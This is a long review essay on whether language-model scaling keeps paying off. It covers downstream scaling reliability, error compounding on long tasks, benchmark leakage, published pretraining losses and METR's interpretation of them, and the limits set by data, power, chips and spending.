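*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often a model's loss predicts its performance on a task. It used 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 tasks, or just 39%, performance followed a simple curve as the loss fell, so results from small models could forecast those of large ones. On the rest, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend.

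Small experimental choices could change the answer. Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets on a reading task, and the one that looked better changed when they measured loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three behaved differently. A test of common sense followed a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in the other, which used fewer answer options and differed in other ways.

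The 39% comes from one set of tasks and one set of models, so it isn't a general rate. Some irregular results may reflect the experiments more than the tasks. For example, a reading test seemed to have no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but the trend appeared in another study with a wider range of losses. The findings are also compatible with those of Du and colleagues, who kept the training text, tokenizer and design fixed and still found that a third of their tasks had a threshold. Lourie and colleagues advise checking that a particular task scales predictably in one's own set-up before relying on a forecast.

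Predicting the best achievable score may be easier than predicting a particular model's score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones, for models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve showing the score that only the top 2% of models beat at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, the estimated score is 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

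Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to older models and checked them against models released in the following three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept beating the old curve. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the best score the researchers would expect from a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. A forecast based on compute can therefore go out of date within months on some tasks while staying accurate on others.

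The curves describe the best results after post-training, so a developer with an ordinary recipe should expect lower scores. Before post-training, models with more compute quite often scored lower than models with less. Compute seems to determine how good a model can become with post-training more reliably than it determines how good the model is when pretraining ends.

### Ceilings and long tasks

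Some tasks may have a limit that no amount of scaling can remove. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the desired answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Suppose there are four equally likely answers and the prompt narrows them to two, so even a perfect model would have to guess between them. The uncertainty was two bits and the prompt removed one, so R* is 0.5.

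The ceiling is 1 for a sum or a formal proof, where the question determines whether an answer is correct. It is lower for a factual question with missing details, but the user can raise it by supplying the details or letting the model look them up. For a poem, the ceiling will stay below 1 because quality is partly a matter of taste. Majumdar illustrates this with published benchmark scores. On the mathematics tests where the top models had similar scores, those scores were nearly perfect. On most writing tests the best scores were well below the maximum, yet the top models had similar scores on all but one.

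The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it is about matching one particular answer. A reader who would be happy with any of a hundred good poems doesn't need the model to guess which one a judge had in mind. The benchmark comparison is also only suggestive, because top models might score alike on writing for other reasons, such as similar training.

Majumdar also shows how errors build up in long answers. If each step has a probability of at least ε of introducing a mistake that ruins the answer and can't be repaired later, the chance that an answer of L steps is good is at most e^(−εL). With ε at 0.01, this limit falls to about 50% after 69 steps. Checking the work along the way slows the decline. This helps more with code than with poetry, because a program can catch many coding errors early.

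The same arithmetic can support scaling. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to the success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds, s is 0.5. At 99% accuracy per step, H is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693. The model's score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, while the model could finish tasks ten times as long. If the value of AI lies in long projects, short tests could make fast progress look slow.

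The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task, that errors are independent and that a single error is fatal. Sinha and colleagues ran a test that doesn't rely on those assumptions. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although they had almost no room to improve on a single step.

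Accuracy fell during the task partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later answers got worse, and making the model larger didn't fix this. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula held, those results would correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, differences that most tests would miss.

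The task is artificial, and a few lines of ordinary code would do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Results on real work can also be worse or better than the formula predicts, because one error can lead to more, but a model may also notice a mistake and fix it.

Returns to compute can still diminish under this argument, too. If ten times the compute halved the error rate, a model could finish tasks twice as long. That may be worth the money, but it is less than a tenfold gain. Task length also stops growing if the error rate stops falling. If ambiguity in the task keeps accuracy at 99% per step, which is possible under Majumdar's argument, a model that can't check its work will stay at about 69 steps however large it becomes.

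### Leaked and saturated tests

All these comparisons depend on test scores, which can mislead even when the scoring is sensible. If the questions and answers appear in the training text, a model can score well because it has memorized them. This leakage usually makes progress look larger than it is, but it can make progress look smaller if an older model was trained on the questions and a newer one wasn't. Developers can also raise scores without leakage by training a model on similar questions. This may teach it a real skill, but it makes the score a poor guide to how well the model does other tasks.

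The questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, became public in February 2025, so models released before then can't have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage by using each model's score on an older mathematics test to predict its AIME score. They then checked whether later models did better than predicted. Across 90 models the later ones did slightly better, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The check is stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one, and it could miss leakage that raised both scores. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by having a program generate new questions for every test.

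Saturation has the opposite effect. Once most models get nearly everything on a test right, their scores are too close to show which model is better, and progress seems to stop. In Hakim's collection, every model solved the same 17.3% of the problems and none solved another 9.8%, so more than a quarter of the questions gave almost no information about which model was better. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but scores on a new test can't be compared directly with those on the old one.

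Mistakes in the official answers also make the top of the scale unreliable. If 2% of the answers are wrong or disputable, a score above 98% may mean only that a model agrees with the mistakes. A small test can't reliably separate models this accurate either. On 100 questions, a model with 99% accuracy makes one error on average, and a model with 99.9% accuracy usually makes none. It takes about a thousand questions to see the gap clearly, yet by Sinha and colleagues' formula the first model can finish 69 steps and the second 693.

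## Have the returns to scale fallen in the largest models?

Critics have forecast a stall in language models several times since 2022. They were partly right, because OpenAI's pretraining made little progress for almost three years, but there has been no general stall. Outsiders could only guess at OpenAI's slow progress until 22 November 2026, when the company published the losses of its own models.

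### The forecasts

In the March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. Marcus thought the field might already be close to diminishing returns and recommended combining neural networks with older, rule-based methods. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, so the warning came too early at best. Marcus also argued that predicting words is different from understanding them. That argument doesn't depend on when returns diminish, and the uneven results on downstream tasks give it some support.

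The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in *AI scaling myths* (June 2024), which set no date for a stall. They argued that nobody can tell from a trend when it will end, that companies were running short of good training text, and that customers' demand for cheap models was making models smaller. Some of what followed fits this argument. By Musk's figures, for example, Grok 4.5 is about half the size of its predecessors. The large gains in pretraining that OpenAI reported for 2026 fit less well.

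In November 2024 several news organisations reported that progress from scaling had stalled. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. By January 2025 people who study AI law were discussing the idea too. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and pointed out that most planned regulation assumed that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs.

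Companies did turn to reasoning models, as Caputo described, and measured abilities then improved faster than before. Anyone who took the reports to mean that AI was about to stop improving was wrong. It is harder to say whether the reports were right about pretraining. Gwern raised this question in the Econlib comments that same month, asking whether the disappointing models had fallen short of the predicted curve.

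### OpenAI's losses

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the reasoning behind the release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict or compress a very large body of data. (The two are equivalent, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space.) On this view, loss is the natural measure of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has also stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

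OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It tested each model after pretraining and before post-training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3. It is far lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2, and lower still for an unreleased model.

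METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The sevenfold figure is uncertain because the steeper line covers only nine months. The Swedish technology site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

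Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pretraining "is not plateauing", as he had also been saying in 2025. He is right about 2026, but the same chart shows something close to a plateau for most of the time before that.

A chart of loss against date can plateau even if scaling still worked. If OpenAI kept the compute behind its base models about the same, the scaling laws would predict a flat line, apart from improvements in method. The chart doesn't give the compute, so it can't show whether the models did worse than the laws predict, and Gwern's question remains open for most of the models.

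The informative exception is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which the press had written about as Orion. It was larger than other models of the time, and Don't Worry About the Vase puts its loss at about the same level as that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. The larger model was therefore better at predicting text, as expected from the scaling laws. It disappointed people because the lower loss seemed to bring them little benefit. The reports of late 2024 are better evidence for diminishing gains in usefulness than for a breakdown of the scaling laws.

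### Why did the loss start to fall faster?

The simplest explanation for the bend in METR's line is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The line bends at almost exactly that point. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary research and use the chips it had bought in the meantime. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another one. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the explanation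 to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

By a rough calculation, catching up could account for much of the acceleration. Two years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year lower the loss by 0.161, an average of about 0.06 a year. That is less than three times the old rate, instead of seven. Even that may overstate the acceleration, because METR drew a single line through 2022 to 2025, and the two bad years would have lowered its slope.

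Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's losses on 4 December with Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. The long flat stretch seems to have been specific to OpenAI, and pretraining did not stall everywhere at once.

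Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, which suggests he doesn't think the largest effects have arrived. If AI assistance were the main cause of the break, we would also expect the break to appear about equally at two companies that both have very good coding models. But the faster fall at Anthropic needs some explanation, and AI tools may have helped OpenAI's researchers solve the problems that had held them back. The two explanations can both be true, and we can't separate them using a chart of dates.

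Toby Ord raised a third possibility, that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out. For example, OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for the change. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that vocabulary size alone can change a loss figure. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large. If it cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.90 would become about 0.95 with no change in the model's predictions, which would hide two years of progress at the old rate.

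This could have made 2024 and 2025 look flatter than they were. It can't explain why the loss fell in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. OpenAI also says the amount of test code is small, which makes each figure less reliable. But all the models predicted the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect them all in much the same way. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a run of improvements from one model to the next.

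The choice of test text could matter too, since a developer can make a model better at predicting code by training it on more code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous choices that may bring gains in pretraining. If OpenAI increased that share in 2026, its models would predict this code better without necessarily improving as much on anything else.

Catching up probably accounts for much of the break, and the tokenizer may have exaggerated the contrast. Neither is a reason to doubt that the 2026 models predict code much better than their predecessors. To resolve the remaining uncertainty, OpenAI would have to publish each model's training compute and its losses on several kinds of text, measured per character instead of per token.

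### What happened to measured ability

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Most are software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

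The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that progress in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes happened while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. They are strong evidence against the claim that models in general were improving more slowly, which is how many people understood the reports of a wall.

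Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have trained models less for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

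The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown here too, with time horizons returning in 2026 or 2027 to their old pace of doubling every seven months. It argued that reinforcement learning had grown quickly because it started from a small share of training compute, and could not keep growing that fast once it became a large share. One commenter already saw a slowdown in a stricter version of the measure, which requires 80% success. As of November 2026, the main measure showed no slowdown, though the forecast runs through the end of 2027.

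The same post compares time horizons with compute. Before 2024, both grew roughly three- to fourfold a year. In 2024 and 2025, the time horizon grew about tenfold a year without a matching increase in compute growth. By this measure, returns to compute had risen. This is weak evidence about pretraining alone, because much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

This evidence depends on what a doubling of the time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth up to early 2025, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, because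 the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

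*General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the ECI's scale is like that of an IQ test. A rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 85 to 100, so a straight line on the ECI need not mean steady progress. Researchers also design benchmarks around what current models can almost do. The acceleration that both Epoch and METR found in 2024 might therefore be a shared error, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. It would be hard to explain away every result this way, but the objection is a good reason not to put much weight on a figure such as 90%.

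### Why loss and ability moved differently

In 2024 and 2025, models' abilities improved faster while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but according to METR the trends in the ECI and METR's own capability index did not change at that point. Techkoll summarises a research note of 5 December in which three METR researchers offer a possible explanation. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens, for example by reasoning at length and correcting mistakes. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss, and the balance between these two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

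The first half of the explanation has good support. Lorica points to GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI, a capability index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov finds something similar for models whose parameters are public. Reasoning models with the same loss still gained ability over time, at an estimated 52% of the rate of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same for code and for web text, though Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

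The second half requires a coincidence, because the ability trend could stay straight in 2026 only if gains from using tokens slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up. OpenAI may have moved people and chips from token use to pretraining, which would make the timing less surprising.

It also matters whose models set the trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another series of LessWrong posts, separates the ECI by company and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later, and doubts the popular view that coding agents caused Anthropic's speedup. If Anthropic's models were setting the overall trend in 2026, a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining could have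 left that trend unchanged.

Alternatively, a given fall in loss may now bring less ability than it used to, a less welcome possibility for OpenAI. GPT-4.5's reception would fit this, as would the lack of a bend in 2026. Such diminishing returns would matter to the people paying for larger models, even if every model reached exactly its predicted loss. The existing data can't distinguish this explanation from METR's. An experiment could do so by giving two base models with different losses the same post-training, then comparing their scores with the same limit on output tokens.

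## Can data, power and money support further scaling?

The Chinchilla results imply that a lab needs about ten times as much text to make good use of a hundred times as much compute. It also needs the chips, the electricity and someone willing to pay for them. Many forecasts of a limit to scaling have been about text, because a company can't expand the internet's supply of text the way it can order more chips.

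### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024. In the revision, which is used here, they put Google's index at about 250 billion pages and used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to estimate that an average page has 7,000 bytes of text. At four bytes per token, this gives roughly 440 trillion tokens for the whole index. Their median is higher, at 510 trillion, because the uncertainties are lopsided, and the 95% range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

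Much of this text is too low in quality to be worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could train on 10 to 40% of it without losing much performance, and that repeating the good part would be as useful as having three to five times as much of it. Keeping 20% and counting it three times, for example, gives 306 trillion tokens. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

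They then combined two forecasts of demand. In one, they assumed that the largest training sets, at about 10 trillion tokens, would keep growing 2.4-fold a year and so reach 300 trillion in just under four years. In the other, they started from projected compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The combined forecast gave a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

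That period has now begun. In a list by Epoch AI that ends in August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 has one of the largest training sets, at 36 trillion tokens. (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 150 trillion, but a smaller version released on the same day has 23 trillion, so the larger figure may include a lot of repetition or be wrong.) The makers of the leading closed models don't publish theirs, but the rule of thumb for compute gives an idea of what they need. For C FLOP and r tokens per parameter, a run needs √(C × r/6) tokens:

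| Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed at 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | Tokens needed at 5×10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 41 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 100 | 91 trillion | 910 trillion |
| 480 (Kimi K2) | 200 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| 2,000 | 410 trillion | 4,100 trillion |

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters (the last row of the table), because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they are right, some developers may already need more than the whole effective stock of data. Pretraining has kept improving anyway, as OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than before.

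The forecast has also been wrong before. In the 2022 version, high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that well-filtered web pages could be better than books and papers, which increased the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that models could train on the same text several times, which increased it another two- to fivefold.

The supply of text may be getting worse in some places, though. Programmers used to post over 200,000 new questions a month on the website Stack Overflow. Within two years of ChatGPT's release they were posting fewer than 50,000, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). Other languages have much less text than English. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, as Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and Beijing plans to build national training sets by 2028.

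### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how many full passes over the training text, called epochs, are useful. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

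They fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes 10.5 times, and 40 passes 14.9 times. The total never exceeds 16 times the original text, but every pass uses as much compute as the first.

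The formula is too optimistic in assuming that repetition never does harm. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss. A second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as new text, but the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four to ten passes. The extra loss from repetition was almost proportional to the number of extra passes divided by the number of different tokens per parameter, so four passes over 10 tokens per parameter added about ten times as much loss as four passes over 100.

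This helps explain why studies disagree about large models. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same text, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text with model size, the best number hardly changed. Their models were much smaller than today's frontier models, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

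A developer short of good text can also accept worse text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that loosening the quality filter worked better than repeating the best text, though quality mattered more as the amount of text grew. Patel and Han cite a similar result for dozens of passes. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found the opposite in German, where models trained repeatedly on a small, information-rich selection consistently outperformed one that always saw new text. Four passes is already ordinary practice. The recipe in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), for example, starts with four passes over 570 billion tokens of filtered web pages.

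### Text written by models

By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, which Villalobos and colleagues calculate is 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on such text may copy its predecessor's mistakes and add its own.

In Nature in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, which happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Rare things disappear first, and the output becomes less and less varied. Suppose a simple model learns word frequencies from a sample of a thousand words. A word that makes up one in every thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, the model will never write it, and no later generation can learn it.

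Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that models needn't collapse if developers keep the real data and add the generated text to it. To see why, suppose each generation learns only an average, from a batch of samples that the previous generation produced. Every batch adds a random error with the same variance, so after 100 generations the variance is 100 times what it was after the first. If each generation instead learns from all the batches so far, including the original real one, the kth batch is only 1/k of the data when it is added, so it adds 1/k² as much variance as the first. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 times the variance after the first generation.

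Developers keep their old data, so they are unlikely to face the worst form of model collapse. New web text is harder to use safely because developers can't always tell which pages were written by AI. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship.

To be worth the compute, generated text must also teach the model something new, not just avoid collapse. It can do so where a program checks the answers, because the check adds information the model didn't have. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its developers started with an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and got trillions of tokens of training material from them. It is less clear whether this works for history or good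 prose. Patel and Han say the leading labs use synthetic data widely but haven't tested whether it can replace new human text. If it can't, Patel and Han expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall.

### Private, visual and expert-made data

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the data shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. It would also seriously breach users' privacy, and rival companies each control part of the text.

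Images and video are easier to obtain. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that they amount to the equivalent of 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion text tokens, respectively, and thought this too little to prevent a shortage. *AI in 2030*, however, says that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more. Both estimates depend on how many tokens one counts per second of video, and neither measures how much a model learns about law or programming from training on it.

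Developers also buy or license text that isn't free online. Some order used books in lots of 1,000 to a million, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. At 100,000 words a book, a million books come to about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the effective stock. Buying books makes sense as a way to get good text, but it can't supply enough for further scaling. Paying people to write wouldn't supply enough either. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

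A small amount of expert work can still be valuable when it teaches a model something it does badly. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, 姚 (2026) describes how Snorkel AI, which sells training data, worked with a New York cancer hospital. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and labelled 3,200 records to check the results, and a program labelled the rest. The finished model identified one type of cancer patient with 93% accuracy. Snorkel AI's revenue has grown 18-fold in a year.

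### Power, chips and delays

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It considered power, chip production, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed because each update to a model has to wait for the one before. It concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that power and chips were the biggest obstacles.

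*AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion a year later, with runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest would need around 10 gigawatts, more than the 9 gigawatts planned by 2029 for all the US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Stargate had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Developers could spread a run over many sites, and Epoch AI has sketched a run that uses a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI has also argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, partly because companies can build their own gas or solar plants.

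Chips may be the firmer limit. *AI in 2030* puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.3-fold a year, and growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at four- to fivefold. One such run used about 2.5% of the world's capacity while it lasted. If runs don't get longer, fourfold growth would raise that share to 40% in five years, and fivefold growth would raise it above 100%. The labs have room to expand for now, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of AI compute in 2025. After that, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, their expansion will depend on how fast the total grows. The most recent figures, in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, show the computing power of newly sold chips growing about 2.5-fold a year, still well below the growth rate of the largest runs.

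Larger data centers also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. A company building at that scale has to commit the money before it knows how good the next few models will be. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, at about the time natural text runs out.

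Growth at nearly the current pace looks possible until about 2030, but it would use up most of the spare chip supply, and it is hard to see how it could continue for long afterwards.

### Spending and returns

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These four companies and Oracle have committed to spend over $3 trillion in future years, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. In June, Epoch AI expected the five companies' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to its overview page *AI data centers*. They would then have to draw on savings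 or raise outside money to keep building.

A single training run costs far less than the data centre, because the same chips are used for many runs and to serve customers. *AI in 2030* puts a run's share of the computing cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with the 3.5-fold Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier. At the 2.5-fold rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would cost around a billion dollars. Salaries and failed experiments add to this, and compute is only about half the cost of developing a model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

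A company can lose money on scaling even if its models improve as the formulas predict. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and half of each dollar of sales is left after the cost of running it. To recover that cost, the company has to make $2 billion in sales before a better model replaces it. If a rival offers something almost as good for half the price, the company may never reach that figure, even though its model is as capable as it hoped. Customers would then get most of the benefit. It's also possible that few people will pay for the improvement, as GPT-4.5's reception suggests.

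So far investors have been willing to take the risk. Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic found that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. *AI in 2030* puts growth in the leading developers' revenue at two- to threefold a year, so revenue has roughly kept up with the cost of training. But if revenue only doubled each year while training costs rose 2.5-fold, training would take almost twice as large a share of revenue after three years, even if every model reached the loss predicted by scaling laws.

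## How much progress comes from scale and how much from better methods?

The rising cost of scaling would matter less if better methods could bring the same improvement with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, which includes new network designs, new training techniques and usually better training data. If it accounts for most of the gains, companies that pay for ever larger training runs may be focusing on the wrong thing. But some methods help much more in large models than in small ones, so much of the progress that seems to come from these methods still depends on scale.

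### Counting better methods as extra compute

Researchers compare scale with better methods by measuring both in units of compute. A method that reaches the same loss with half the training compute counts as a doubling of compute. A model's "effective compute" is its actual training compute multiplied by all such gains.

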